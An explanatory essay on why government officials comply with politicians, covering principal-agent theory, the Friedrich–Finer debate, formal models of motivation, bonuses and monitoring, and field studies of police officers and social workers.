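# Do Officials Comply Because They Are Watched or Because They Want To?

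## The question and the terms it needs

Governments carry out their laws through officials such as caseworkers, police officers, tax inspectors, teachers, and the staff of ministries and regulators. Elected politicians depend on these officials, but there are far too many for them to watch. Political scientists and economists have argued since at least the 1940s about why officials mostly do as politicians ask. Inspection and the threat of punishment must explain some of this compliance, and so must officials' own wish to do the job. The argument is over how much each contributes and whether relying on one weakens the other.

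A caseworker in a welfare office decides claims for a benefit. She interviews the claimant, reads the papers, may phone a former employer, and then grants or refuses the claim. Her supervisor sees the decision, but not whether she phoned the employer, how long she spent on the file, or whether she had made up her mind before the interview. To find out whether the decision was right, he would have to redo her work, and if he did that for every file, the office wouldn't need her.

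So the superior waits for signs of trouble. The economist Canice Prendergast, in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), takes this to be the normal way of overseeing officials, with superiors investigating where a mistake seems likely and complaints being the most common sign of one. The political scientist James Q. Wilson had noticed the same habit in police managers, who try to secure compliance "by attending to alarms".

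People are more likely to complain about mistakes that hurt them than about mistakes in their favour. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), a later draft by Prendergast, gives the example of a shop assistant who makes random errors with change. The customers he short-changes complain, but few of the others do. Similarly, a welfare claimant who is wrongly refused has good reason to complain, while one who gets money he isn't entitled to is unlikely to. An official who understands this can focus on avoiding complaints instead of deciding cases correctly. *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005), an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, gives the example of a police officer who lets a suspect go because an arrest might bring an accusation of excessive force. This example illustrates the incentive but doesn't establish how often officers act on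 it.

### Principals, agents and what passes between them

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. The principal can be a legislature, a minister or an office supervisor, and the agent can be an agency or a single official. Most people in a hierarchy are both. The supervisor, for example, is the caseworker's principal and the ministry's agent.

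The terms come from the study of firms and fit government less well. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, start with a company owner who wants profit and hires managers to get the workers to produce it. For the American federal government, they compare voters to the owner, the president and Congress to the managers, and officials to the workers. But voters have no single aim comparable to profit. The president and Congress also both have authority over the same officials and compete to direct them, so an official may receive conflicting instructions.

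Monitoring is any way the principal learns what the agent did, such as an inspection, an audit, a camera, a report or a complaint from a member of the public. A sanction is a penalty, or the loss of a reward, that follows when the principal detects non-compliance. How much a sanction deters depends heavily on the chance of detection. If the caseworker has a 2 per cent chance of being caught when she skips a check, and the penalty is a month's pay, her average loss per skipped check is less than half a day's pay. A supervisor who can't raise the chance of detection has to rely on a very heavy penalty or on something else.

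Intrinsic motivation is the main possible explanation for compliance besides monitoring. It is the value an agent places on doing the task, or on its result, apart from any pay or penalty. Prendergast's examples are making a difference, helping people in need and keeping the nation safe. The wish for colleagues' respect is a borderline case. Colleagues do watch, and can make an idle official's life unpleasant, but they aren't acting on the principal's behalf and may not want what the principal wants.

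### Effort and direction

Compliance means that the agent does what the principal has asked for. It covers both how hard the official works and whether the work goes in the direction ordered, which don't always go together in practice.

Three labels help to keep them separate. The labels come from the title of *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), in which the political scientists Brehm and Gates concluded that supervisors' powers of coercion have little to do with how hard officials work. Working is effort toward the principal's policy. Shirking is withholding effort, and the economists Distefano and Reito include using working time for personal needs. Sabotage is effort directed against the policy.

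Simple arithmetic shows how sabotage differs from extreme shirking. Let *e* be effort, from 0 to 1, and let *d* be +1 when the effort serves the policy and −1 when it works against it. The principal gets *e* × *d*, which is close to 1 from a diligent loyal official, close to 0 from a shirker, and close to −1 from a diligent opponent. Anything that raises *e* therefore helps the principal when the agent agrees with the policy and harms him when she doesn't, so a minister whose official detests the policy is better off if that official is lazy. Real disagreement comes in degrees, so *d* should really be a scale, but the conclusion still holds.

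An official's own motives can for this reason secure effort and defeat direction at the same time. Our caseworker may care so much about poor families that she stays until eight in the evening, and for the same reason read every doubtful file in the claimant's favour. Her colleague may stay just as late out of a conviction that half the claimants are cheats. Neither of them is shirking, and the legislature may have wanted neither result. (Prendergast goes further and argues that a principal can sometimes do better with a biased official than with one who shares his own views, though that argument needs a formal model.)

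The Environmental Protection Agency had this trouble on a larger scale in the early 1980s. Ann Burford, whom President Reagan had appointed to run the agency, and the White House budget office tried to slow or block environmental restrictions dating from the Carter years. Career staff in the programme and enforcement offices wanted more active regulation, for professional and personal reasons, and went on doing their jobs "regardless", as the political scientist B. Dan Wood puts it. Wood, whose account Johnson and Libecap follow, thinks this resistance helped to undermine Burford.

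That looked like sabotage from the White House, but Congress had authorised the regulations these people were enforcing, so by that standard they were working. Whether officials are working or sabotaging therefore depends on which principal they are judged against, and when there are two principals, the same work can count as both.

Herbert Kaufman's 1960 study described employees of the United States Forest Service as highly motivated and dedicated to the agency's mission, which for most of its history meant supplying the timber and grazing industries. As environmental politics grew stronger, the agency hired different specialists. In 1972 the Department of Agriculture employed 4,945 professional foresters and 121 wildlife biologists, nearly all of them in the Forest Service; by 1991 it had 5,399 and 1,159. Over the same period more employees began to challenge the agency's policy, and an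 association that claimed 2,000 members openly encouraged opposition to timber sales. This evidence is loose, since headcounts and the existence of a pressure group don't show how anyone's daily work on timber sales changed. It does suggest that a devoted workforce can still disagree with the government about what its mission should be.

Shirking can also be political. Johnson and Libecap expect officials who disagree with a new policy to lose enthusiasm and work less. A supervisor can't tell from a slow file alone whether the caseworker is bored or disapproves of the rule, yet closer supervision is a more obvious remedy for boredom than for disagreement. Open sabotage by senior officials seems to be rare in modern democracies, which makes quieter resistance more important to understand.

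### Friedrich against Finer

The best-known debate over this question took place early in the Second World War between two political scientists, Carl Friedrich of Harvard and the British scholar Herman Finer. Jackson (2009) writes in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate* that it has shaped both the theory and practice of government in much of the Western world since the 1940s.

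Friedrich opened this debate in 1940 with the essay *Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility*. He argued that officials make policy while carrying it out, and rejected the older view that politicians decide and administrators execute. No statute settles every case, and the choices left to officials are often technical ones that a legislature can neither foresee nor judge. Friedrich reasoned that if outside bodies can't control such choices, the official's own sense of duty has to, backed by the standards of a profession whose members know the subject well enough to judge the work.

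His strongest reason is that punishment does little about inaction. He wrote that an official should answer for inaction as much as for wrong action, and that a government has to encourage initiative even at the risk of mistakes. Outside correction is poor at this because it catches wrongful arrests, which people complain about, but seldom catches an officer's failure to make an arrest that was needed. When no one would notice the failure, only an officer who wants to do the job properly will act.

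The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) contains a more recent version of the same idea. We don't pay doctors, architects or software engineers by the piece, because no one can measure the quality of such complex services well enough. Instead, we rely on the standards they absorbed in training and their pride in the work, so they "in effect monitor themselves".

Finer replied in 1941 with *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government*. He granted that he and Friedrich agreed on most of the facts, but called Friedrich's position "radically different" from his own. One of Finer's complaints was about Friedrich's opening example, the Munich Pact, the 1938 agreement that let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Friedrich presumably chose it to show how little officials' responsibility to Parliament achieves. Finer objected that outside checks are weakest in foreign policy,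 so we can learn little from it about the rest of government.

Finer's main concern was who corrects an official when her conscience is wrong. She may be expert, hard-working and sincere, and still be mistaken about what the public wants. If she answers only to herself and to colleagues with the same training, nobody can tell her so or stop her. Finer thought such self-control would probably lead to rule by administrators, so he argued that elected representatives had to set policy and have the power to correct and punish officials who departed from it. He also held that this responsibility contributes to efficiency in the long run.

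Friedrich is more convincing about effort and skill, the half of compliance that the caseworker's supervisor cannot control. The professions are decent evidence that people can work well with little supervision. Finer is more convincing about the other half, direction. The Forest Service employees who opposed their own agency's policy acted on professional ties and strong beliefs, much the same things Friedrich relied on to keep officials responsible. The EPA staff are a less clear example, because they could argue that Congress supported them.

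Finer made the testable claim that an official's moral responsibility holds up where political responsibility is strict and decays where it is slack. If so, a government that relaxes its controls will also lose its officials' inner sense of duty. Later researchers considered the opposite possibility, that close control weakens this sense of duty.

### Wilson's puzzle

Half a century later, James Q. Wilson reversed the question. His *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989) compares getting a driver's licence with ordering a Big Mac. McDonald's is also a bureaucracy, with rules for virtually every detail of its employees' behaviour, so the rules and red tape that people tend to blame don't by themselves explain the difference. Wilson is puzzled by the government employees. In a line that Prendergast quotes, he writes that "what is surprising is that bureaucrats work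 at all" when they could shirk at every opportunity.

Civil-service rules make the puzzle harder. Under the American federal rules that Johnson and Libecap described in 1994, pay and promotion were based on time on the job. Pay rises generally went to everyone at once, and virtually all career employees were guaranteed tenure. Supervisors rated almost everyone satisfactory or better, and there was little money for performance bonuses. Suppose the caseworker works under such rules. Her salary is the same whether or not she spends an extra hour on a difficult file, and a supervisor who somehow found out that she had skipped the hour could do little about it.

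In 1971 the economist William Niskanen argued that senior officials work diligently out of self-interest, to enlarge their agency's budget, because a bigger agency brings them promotion, higher pay and prestige. Johnson and Libecap tested the claim about pay and found that, among senior administrative and professional employees, an agency had to more than double in size for salaries to rise by 3.3 per cent relative to an agency that did not grow. Prestige may still motivate officials, but they have almost no salary incentive to enlarge their agency.

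Officials still have other selfish reasons to comply. Governments do dismiss officials for gross misconduct, and losing a secure job is painful. Fear of dismissal may explain why the caseworker doesn't take bribes, but it hardly explains the extra telephone call. Some professionals also want to impress private employers who might hire them later, which probably matters more to a government lawyer than to a welfare caseworker.

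Wilson gave weight to a sense of mission, which lets administrators "economize on other kinds of incentives". In his 1983 study of disability claims at the Social Security Administration, where the work is much like the caseworker's, Jerry Mashaw also stressed administrators' personal values and their identification with the agency's goals.

The rules may also affect which officials have a reason to stay and learn the job. In a formal model, Gailmard and Patty (2007) find that discretion over policy makes it worthwhile to gain expertise and stay in service only for officials who care about policy, so an expert civil service is also a politicised one. If they are right, the officials most willing to work hard without supervision also have their own views about what the policy should be.

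## How pay, penalties and motivation combine in formal models

Economists have built models of Wilson's puzzle in which one can work out how much diligence a penalty buys and how much an official's own motives add. The simplest begins with a person who cares only about money and ease. Let *c* be what an effort costs her, *p* the chance that the principal detects shirking, and *L* what she loses if he does. She works only if

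*p* × *L* ≥ *c*

For the caseworker who risked a month's pay, the expected penalty, *p* × *L*, was about three hours' pay per skipped check. She will make a check that takes an hour but skip one that takes a full day. To get her to make the longer check, her supervisor would have to more than double either the penalty or the chance of detection.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how large *L* is when the worst an employer can do is dismiss someone. A dismissed worker loses only the difference between her job and her next-best prospect. If all employers paid the same and jobs were plentiful, she would find an equally good post at once, and everyone would shirk. Employers therefore have to pay a premium. In this model the wage must exceed unemployment benefit plus the cost of effort by at least

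*c* × (*a* + *s* + *r*) / *q*

Here *q* is the yearly rate at which the employer detects a shirker, *a* the rate at which unemployed people find work, *s* the rate at which workers leave for reasons unrelated to shirking, and *r* the rate at which they discount the future. In an invented example, *a* is 0.5, *s* is 0.1, *r* is 0.05, and a worker would give up 4,000 dollars a year to avoid the effort. If the employer detects shirkers after two years on average (*q* = 0.5), the premium is 5,200 dollars. If detection takes ten years on average (*q* = 0.1), the premium is 26,000 dollars.

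Shapiro and Stiglitz were writing about firms. But under civil-service rules that all but guarantee tenure, *L* is close to zero for ordinary idleness, so the condition fails at almost any level of monitoring. An official who puts a value *m* on doing the job properly will still work if *p* × *L* + *m* ≥ *c*. This explains why she works, but only by assuming the motive. The models below are more useful because they connect the motive to the principal's choices, such as whom he hires and what he asks for.

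### Mission and bonus

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) consider a principal who hires one agent for a project that either succeeds or fails. In a school, the project might be to teach a particular curriculum well. The agent's effort *e* is the probability of success. Effort lowers her payoff by *e*²/2, so each extra bit lowers it by more than the last. The principal can't observe effort, but he can observe success and pays a bonus *b* when the project succeeds. Success is worth π to him and, apart from the bonus, θ to her, where θ is higher when her idea of the mission matches his.

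Her expected gain from effort is *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2. A little more effort brings her *b* + θ and costs her *e*, so she stops where the two are equal, at

*e* = *b* + θ

The principal keeps π − *b* from each success, so he expects (π − *b*)(*b* + θ), less whatever fixed wage he pays. A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves him less of it. If the agent has no attractive job elsewhere, his best choice is

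*b* = (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is larger than π

Suppose a principal values success at 0.6. He first hires an official who is indifferent to the mission, and then one who values success at 0.3. Later, a new government that also values success at 0.6 changes the mission to one the second official does not care about, but leaves the bonus unchanged.

| Situation | θ | Bonus | Effort | Principal's gain before the fixed wage |
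|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent official | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Motivated official | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Same official after the mission changes | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The motivated official works 50% harder than the indifferent one for half the bonus. After the change of government, her effort falls by two-thirds, to half the indifferent official's level. An agency that saved on bonuses by hiring people who believed in its mission is thus more exposed to a change of government than one that hired people motivated by pay. The new government can double the bonus, which would raise effort only to 0.30, or wait for different people to join. Besley and Ghatak expect morale to fall during the transition and recover as staff and mission match again. They suggest this may be a case for politicised bureaucracies, in which staff change along with political preferences.

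The same arithmetic gives one reason public agencies resist reform. The principal's gain depends on the sum of π and θ. A reform that raises π from 0.6 to 0.7 but lowers θ from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves him worse off, even though any financial measure that ignores the staff would show an improvement.

The table also shows why comparing agencies can mislead. The official with the smaller bonus works harder, so bonuses and effort will tend to move in opposite directions across agencies. For any one official in this model, a larger bonus always produces more effort, so the pattern across agencies comes entirely from differences in who works at each one.

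Sanctions work much the same way in the model. If the official expects to lose 0.15 for a failure instead of gaining 0.15 for a success, she again chooses an effort of 0.45. But Besley and Ghatak limit the use of fines by assuming that the agent has no savings and that her pay can't fall below a minimum.

Motivation doesn't always increase effort. When an official has good offers elsewhere, the principal has to match them, and the outside offer alone then determines how hard the official works. Suppose the offer is good enough to require an effort of 0.5. The principal saves money by giving a motivated official a bonus of 0.2 instead of the 0.5 an indifferent one would get, but both work equally hard.

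*Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* tested the theory in three experiments. A prosocial mission allowed principals to spend less on incentives. But effort and piece rates were no different when subjects were matched to a mission than when they were assigned one at random, even in a pool selected for its motivation. The results support the idea that motivation can stand in for pay, but count against the claim that matching helps further. They are weaker evidence about officials who must carry out a mission that repels them.

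The model doesn't cover that case either, because θ can't be negative. Even if we let θ fall to −0.2 with a bonus of 0.15, an unhappy official makes no effort but doesn't work against the policy. The model therefore describes shirking after a change of mission, but not sabotage. It also assumes that the principal can see what kind of official he is hiring and can recognise success. The second assumption is strong for a welfare office, where checking a decision may mean doing the work again.

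### Slackers and zealots

The officials in that model already know how to do their jobs. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty ask why an official would make the effort to develop expertise. Much of the knowledge that makes her useful, such as how an agency's records system works or the details of one policy, is worth little to other employers. Learning it takes effort, and she benefits only if she stays and has some say in how the knowledge is used.

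The model has a legislature and an official, and lasts two periods. In each period, events push the outcome of policy up or down by an amount that only an expert can foresee. The legislature decides how much discretion to allow, meaning how far the official may move policy from a default. After the first period, the official can leave for a better-paid private job. Officials are either slackers, who care only about money and effort, or zealots, who also care about the outcome of policy and want a somewhat different one from the legislature's. The legislature can't tell which type it has.

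A slacker never becomes an expert, since expertise takes effort and doesn't raise her pay. She also leaves after the first period. The threat of dismissal can't discipline her, because dismissal would only send her to a better-paid job.

A zealot can use expertise to steer policy toward what she wants. Gailmard and Patty assume that expertise isn't worth acquiring for one period of influence but may be for two, so she will invest in it only if her tenure is reasonably secure. She also needs discretion, because without it her expertise would not change policy, and influence over policy is all that compensates her for giving up a higher outside wage.

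The legislature accepts this because a biased expert can serve it better than an impartial clerk. Suppose it wants an outcome of 0, and events will push the result to either +1 or −1 with equal probability. A clerk who can't foresee the direction will miss the target by 1. An expert zealot who wants 0.4 and has full discretion will produce 0.4 every time, which the legislature prefers to a miss of 1. If she wanted 1.5, giving her full discretion would be worse for the legislature than relying on the clerk. When disagreement is large enough, the legislature in the model grants no discretion.

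The legislature would most like a slacker with expertise, who would carry out its wishes without any agenda of her own. This is the civil-service ideal of neutral competence. Neutral people exist in the model, but the legislature can't give them a reason to learn, because they don't value discretion and the pay scale doesn't reward expertise. Raising everyone's pay above the outside wage would keep slackers in the service without making them learn anything.

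Sometimes no official develops expertise, and the agency consists of clerks who follow the default and leave. This happens when tenure is insecure, when government pay is too far below outside pay, or when learning takes too much effort. It also happens when nearly everyone is a zealot. An official who expects another zealot to replace her can take the better-paid job and let her successor do the learning, so officials free-ride on each other's expertise as people do with other public goods.

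These conclusions depend heavily on the pay rules. Gailmard and Patty rule out extra pay for expertise, partly because American civil-service pay left little room for it. If a government could test for expertise and pay for it, it could buy some expertise from slackers. If it can't observe what officials have learned, extra pay doesn't help and the conclusions still hold. Gailmard and Patty also assume that the legislature doesn't punish officials for bad outcomes, and that it disagrees with the zealots at least a little. If it didn't disagree with them at all, zealots would serve as neutral experts.

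Tenure has opposite effects in these models. It removes the threat of dismissal, on which the shirking condition depends, but it also gives zealots enough time in office to make learning worthwhile. Determining which effect is larger in practice requires evidence on merit systems.

### When the best official is a biased one

In Besley and Ghatak's model, the principal looks for people who share his mission, but Prendergast argues that the principal should often prefer people who don't. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, an official decides whether a client gets something such as a benefit, a visa, a medical test or release from custody. She can investigate carefully, which takes more effort, or carelessly. The principal wants accurate decisions, and officials differ in how much they care about the client.

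An official who cares about clients will investigate carefully if accurate decisions benefit them on average. No heart patient wants an operation he doesn't need, for example, so the most sympathetic doctor will diagnose most carefully. But a tax cheat gains more from avoiding an audit than an honest taxpayer loses by having one, so taxpayers as a group are better off with careless inspectors. An inspector who sympathises with them therefore has a reason to investigate less carefully, while one who dislikes them has a reason to investigate more carefully.

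Welfare lies in between, because everyone wants the benefit but the deserving want it more. Suppose it is worth 10 to a claimant who qualifies and 6 to one who doesn't. If nobody ever corrects mistakes, the first claimant gains 10 from careful work and the second loses 6. Accuracy is good for claimants on balance, so the sympathetic caseworker works harder. Now suppose that claimants can complain, and that supervisors as a result reverse half of all wrongful refusals but only a tenth of wrongful awards. The first claimant now gains only 5 from careful work, because half of wrongful refusals would be reversed anyway, while the second still loses 5.4. Accuracy is now slightly bad for claimants on balance, so the hostile caseworker works harder, and a good complaints system can therefore make hostile officials more useful.

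Prendergast points out that real workforces roughly fit the theory. In a 1964 survey by Peabody, 83 per cent of social workers rated service to clients as important, while 9 per cent mentioned obligations to taxpayers or the general public. Studies of the police describe officers as suspicious and cynical. This evidence is weak because the job may have produced these attitudes, and nobody compared the accuracy of sympathetic and hostile officials doing the same work.

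The argument also assumes that the principal can see whatever information the official has gathered, so the official's bias affects how hard she looks but not what she reports. Many readers will find this hard to accept. It excludes caseworkers who interpret doubtful files to suit their own sympathies. If officials can slant their findings, a hostile one may work hard to produce wrongful refusals, and the case for hiring her becomes much weaker.

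A principal who knows which bias he wants may still not get it, because when he can't see applicants' preferences, the people who apply tend to come from both extremes. Those who share his aims apply to advance them, and their strongest opponents apply to obstruct them. People with moderate views have less reason to accept the pay. This result depends on applicants caring what happens to clients even when someone else makes the decision. In Besley and Ghatak's model, by contrast, an agent gets no benefit from a project she isn't part of. Prendergast concedes that, taken literally, his assumption implies that pacifists would join the army in wartime to kill fewer people than their replacements would.

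Higher pay may not solve this problem, since it also attracts people who come only for the money. In the 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, higher wages lower average effort in some conditions. The abstract of the 2007 published version no longer lists this among the main results, so it is best treated as a possibility.

### If motives respond to incentives

All three models treat an official's motives as fixed. She may leave, or find that the mission has changed, but a bonus or an inspection doesn't alter what she cares about. Besley and Ghatak can therefore call motivation a "perfect substitute" for the bonus. In *e* = *b* + θ, a unit of either raises *e* by the same amount. They say in their conclusion that the subject needs a fuller treatment of how a principal's actions might strengthen or weaken motivation.

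Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* offers one reason why incentives might weaken motivation. People do good deeds partly for their reputation or self-respect, and a reward or punishment casts doubt on why they did them. A caseworker who telephones former employers unprompted shows that she is conscientious. Once her supervisor logs the calls and penalises anyone who skips them, making a call no longer shows much about her. In their theory, this loss of reputation or self-respect can cancel part of the incentive's effect or outweigh it.

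A small change to the earlier example shows how much is at stake. Let each unit of bonus destroy *k* units of motivation, so that the official who began with θ = 0.3 now chooses

*e* = 0.3 + (1 − *k*)*b*

If *k* is 2, the earlier bonus of 0.15 reduces her effort to 0.15, half of what it would be with no bonus. If *k* is 0.5, the same bonus raises her effort from 0.30 to 0.375, but the principal's gain falls from 0.18 to about 0.17, and his best bonus is zero. An incentive can therefore make people work harder and still leave the principal worse off, which an experimenter who measured only effort would miss.

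The shirking condition changes in a similar way. More inspection helps only if it raises *p* × *L* by more than it lowers *m*. Where *L* is nearly zero, as it is for many tenured officials, more inspection barely raises *p* × *L* and may still lower *m*.

Finer's view that officials' sense of duty holds up where their accountability is strict corresponds to a negative *k*. If *k* were −0.5, the principal's best bonus would be 0.2, more than in the original model, and the official's effort would rise to 0.6.

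## What Brehm and Gates found about supervision and effort

The models don't show how much penalties and motives matter in a real office. John Brehm and Scott Gates studied this question for two decades, and their early answer was that motives matter more.

In *When Supervision Fails to Induce Compliance*, Brehm and Gates (1994) complained that most studies of supervision focused too much on the supervisor and too little on the subordinate. They modeled both as having motives and limits, and used the model to look for the conditions under which supervision fails. They concluded that a subordinate's compliance depends more on her existing dispositions than on how often or how severely her supervisor punishes her.

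*Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* followed three years later, using computer simulations and statistical tests on surveys, field observations and administrative records. In it, Brehm and Gates attributed officials' hard work to the nature of their jobs and the influence of colleagues and clients. A reviewer for *Choice*, a magazine for academic librarians, wrote that this finding would surprise no one who had spent time inside government.

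### Why penalties have so little effect

In a passage that Gill and Waterman quote in *Solidary and Functional Costs* (2004), Brehm and Gates note that supervisors in firms and public agencies face the same limits on what they can find out. Government supervisors also usually have only weak penalties to impose.

A hypothetical office, far simpler than Brehm and Gates's simulations, shows how these limits work together. One supervisor oversees 20 caseworkers, who together decide 200 files a week. He checks a file by redoing it, which takes two hours. He has 20 hours a week for this, so he can check ten files, or one in twenty. A caseworker saves an hour by skipping a proper check. If he catches her, the maximum penalty is two hours' pay, so her expected penalty is at most six minutes' pay.

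The time that caseworkers would willingly spend on a proper check with nobody watching is spread evenly from nothing to two hours. The ten who would spend at least an hour do the check without supervision. One more does it when threatened with the loss of six minutes' pay.

The last column of the table adds the influence of colleagues. Doing the check is worth half an hour more to each caseworker if everyone else does it and half an hour less if nobody does. In between, the value rises in proportion to the share who do it.

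| Situation | Caseworkers who do the check | The same, with colleagues' influence |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 10 | 10 |
| One file in twenty checked | 11 | 12 |
| Twice the checks or twice the penalty | 12 | 14 |
| Twice the checks and twice the penalty | 14 | 18 |
| One file in twenty checked, everyone willing to give half an hour more | 16 | 20 |

Doubling the checks takes up the supervisor's whole week and, leaving aside the influence of colleagues, adds about as much work as one extra caseworker would do. Having staff who were each willing to work half an hour more would add as much as five.

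With other numbers, supervision could matter more than dispositions. If the supervisor could dock 20 hours' pay, the expected penalty would be an hour's pay, and everyone would do the check however little they cared about it. The conclusion that dispositions matter more therefore applies where supervisors have little time and weak penalties. That describes the American civil service fairly well, but not every employer.

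The effect of checks and penalties also depends on how dispositions vary among the caseworkers. Suppose ten of them would each give two hours and the other ten nothing. None of the extra checks or penalties in the table would then change anyone's behaviour, because the first ten already do the work and small penalties only affect people who are nearly willing, unlike the other ten.

Brehm and Gates treat colleagues' influence as an alternative to coercion, but in this office it makes coercion more effective. Checking one file in twenty gets one more caseworker to comply if colleagues don't influence each other and two more if they do, because each person the supervisor deters becomes an example to the others. Evidence that officials copy their colleagues therefore doesn't show that supervision is unimportant.

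### Functional and solidary preferences

Brehm and Gates distinguished two of the motives that make people work without being forced. A subordinate has functional preferences if he gets satisfaction from "performing the very things that he is supposed to do". He has solidary preferences if he gets it from "the friendship with fellow employees" or from their respect. Our caseworker has both if she phones the former employer partly because she wants the decision to be right and partly because the woman at the next desk always phones.

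Functional preferences favour compliance by definition, because they are preferences for doing what the official is supposed to do. A caseworker who decides every doubtful claim in the claimant's favour doesn't have them in this sense, at least if the legislature wanted claims tested. Yet she and a colleague who loves applying the rules will give the same answer when surveyed about whether they find their work worthwhile. Solidary preferences can encourage or discourage compliance, because a newcomer may join an office where everyone works late or one where everyone takes long lunches.

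Brehm and Gates used surveys to study federal employees. Gill and Waterman report that these employees' top choice of reward for good performance was a raise in base pay or a one-time bonus. Recognition from others and a greater sense of accomplishment came second. Gill and Waterman classify recognition as a solidary benefit and accomplishment as a functional one.

This ranking only modestly supports the idea that officials work for the sake of the job, since money came first. It fits better with the idea that supervisors could seldom give these employees the reward they wanted most, because civil-service rules left so little room for bonuses. Recognition is easy to give, and a supervisor can offer it as well as a colleague can, so a wish for it doesn't show that supervisors are unimportant.

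People also don't always work for the rewards they want. Someone who says in a survey that she values accomplishment may still skip the phone call. The question about rewards is a crude measure of motive, even compared with other researchers' questionnaires on public service motivation, a disposition to serve the public.

Caring about the job can also lead people to leave it. Gill and Waterman applied Brehm and Gates's two terms to political appointees, using a survey of 532 people who held full-time posts requiring Senate confirmation between 1964 and 1984. They treated stress as a burden of the work and of the relationships that come with it. Forty of the appointees had resigned over a policy disagreement or left because a superior asked them to, and they were concentrated at the higher levels of stress.

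Forty unusual departures are weak evidence about turnover in general, but short tenure does matter for supervision. Earlier studies that Gill and Waterman cite put the average appointee's time in office at about two years, and many appointees leave just as they have learned the job and come to trust their career staff. A supervisor who has only just learned how an agency works can't easily tell whether its officials are shirking.

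### Police officers and their sergeants

Observers can ride along with police officers and record how they spend a shift, which gives researchers better evidence than a survey. Library records link Brehm and Gates's 1997 book to observations that the sociologist Albert Reiss directed in Boston, Chicago and Washington in 1966. They link a later chapter by Brehm, Gomez and Gates, *Donut shops, speed traps, and paperwork* (2003), to the Police Services Study of 1977, which covered the areas of Rochester, St. Louis and St. Petersburg. The two works therefore seem to use observations of different officers in different cities, made eleven years apart.

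The book was about whether officials work, shirk or sabotage. In the chapter, Brehm and colleagues turned to how supervision affects the way officials divide their time among tasks. An officer who spends the afternoon on paperwork is working, but she isn't stopping speeding drivers. A sergeant who can't make her work harder may still be able to move her from paperwork to traffic stops.

*Field Supervisor Behaviour and Officer on Duty Personal Business* (Johnson 2008) attributes more influence to supervisors than the 1997 book did. (He is not the Johnson of Johnson and Libecap.) The study used observations of 922 patrol officers and 27 field supervisors from 24 police agencies. Observers spent more than 7,000 hours with them in the summer of 1977, in the same three areas as the Police Services Study, so the data are almost certainly the same.

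Officers did less personal business when their supervisors avoided it themselves and when supervisors often met them face to face in the field. Officers whose supervisors abused their own free patrol time did more of it.

Johnson's result shows that supervisors have influence. But Brehm and Gates claimed that supervisors' power to *coerce* explains little, and a sergeant who runs errands on duty isn't coercing anybody. If officers learn how to behave from the people around them, they can learn from the sergeant too. On this reading, Johnson's result supports the part of Brehm and Gates's account that deals with colleagues.

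But an officer may also reason that a sergeant who does personal shopping on duty is unlikely to punish him for doing the same. Her bad example would then work by lowering the penalty he expects, which is the mechanism Brehm and Gates thought unimportant. Johnson's observations can't separate imitation from a reduced fear of punishment.

Face-to-face contact is ambiguous for similar reasons. A sergeant who visits often is more likely to catch an officer at home, but she may also bring advice, company or another task, and her visits take up time he might have spent on personal business. If contact worked mainly through detection, it would be the clearest evidence here against Brehm and Gates, but showing that would require knowing what the sergeants did when they arrived.

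The design also has weaknesses. With 27 supervisors in 24 agencies, most departments can have supplied only one, so it is hard to distinguish a lax sergeant from a lax or quiet department. In a suburb with few calls, both the sergeant and her officers have time for errands. The more than 7,000 hours also average roughly seven and a half per person, about one shift, which isn't long for judging anyone's habits. Even a weak correlation would not have settled whether supervision works, because if supervisors mostly visit their idlest officers, their visits will look useless even when they help.

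Researchers were observing everyone in these studies. An officer with a researcher in the passenger seat probably behaves better than usual, so the records may understate shirking. They may also understate how much supervisors matter, because the researcher is already doing some of the watching.

The age of the data matters for the same reason. In 1966 and 1977, a sergeant who wanted to know where a patrol car was had to use the radio or go and look. Vehicle tracking and body cameras have since made an unauthorised stop much easier to detect, but they help less in judging whether an officer who was in the right place did the right thing. It would be a mistake to apply any estimate of the effect of supervision in these cities to a modern force, or to a country where a superior can easily dismiss officers.

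More recent evidence from Dallas shows that police effort does depend on the burden it places on the officer. An arrest near the end of a shift usually means overtime, and Chalfin and Gonçalves found that officers make fewer but better arrests then. Officers also make fewer late arrests on days when they have a second job to go to. Chalfin and Gonçalves conclude that the personal burden on officers has a major effect on the amount and quality of enforcement.

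An officer presumably cares about public safety as much in the last hour of a shift as in the first, but *c*, the cost of effort, changes. If a few hours' delay in getting home changes whom officers arrest, a penalty of similar size would probably affect their behavior too, provided they expected to suffer it. The Dallas results therefore suggest that supervision often fails because the expected penalty is small, rather than because officials with strong motives are indifferent to costs. The rise in arrest quality is also evidence against calling every missed arrest shirking, since officers seem to skip the weaker arrests.

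### Social workers and trust

Social workers are even harder to watch than patrol officers. Kramer and Cook explain the difficulty in *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, where they summarize Brehm and Gates's (2004) chapter, *Supervisors as Trust Brokers*. Supervisors are legally responsible for what their social workers do, but civil-service rules limit how closely they can supervise. The confidentiality agreements that protect the relationship between social worker and client also limit what supervisors can know.

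Brehm and Gates analysed this as a game with three players. The supervisor decides whether to monitor. The social worker decides whether to "pull" a case, which means making a client ineligible for state support after conduct that warrants losing it. The client decides whether to reform. The client has little reason to reform if he thinks the social worker will never pull his case, and she has little reason to pull it if she expects her supervisor to give way when the client complains.

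Each player revises his beliefs about the others as the game goes on. In an invented example, a supervisor thinks a new social worker is as likely to be conscientious as lax. Conscientious social workers pull 90 per cent of the cases they should, and lax ones pull 30 per cent. If he examines one such case and finds that she pulled it, his confidence that she is conscientious should rise from 50 to 75 per cent. A supervisor therefore has to check some of the work before he can reasonably stop monitoring it.

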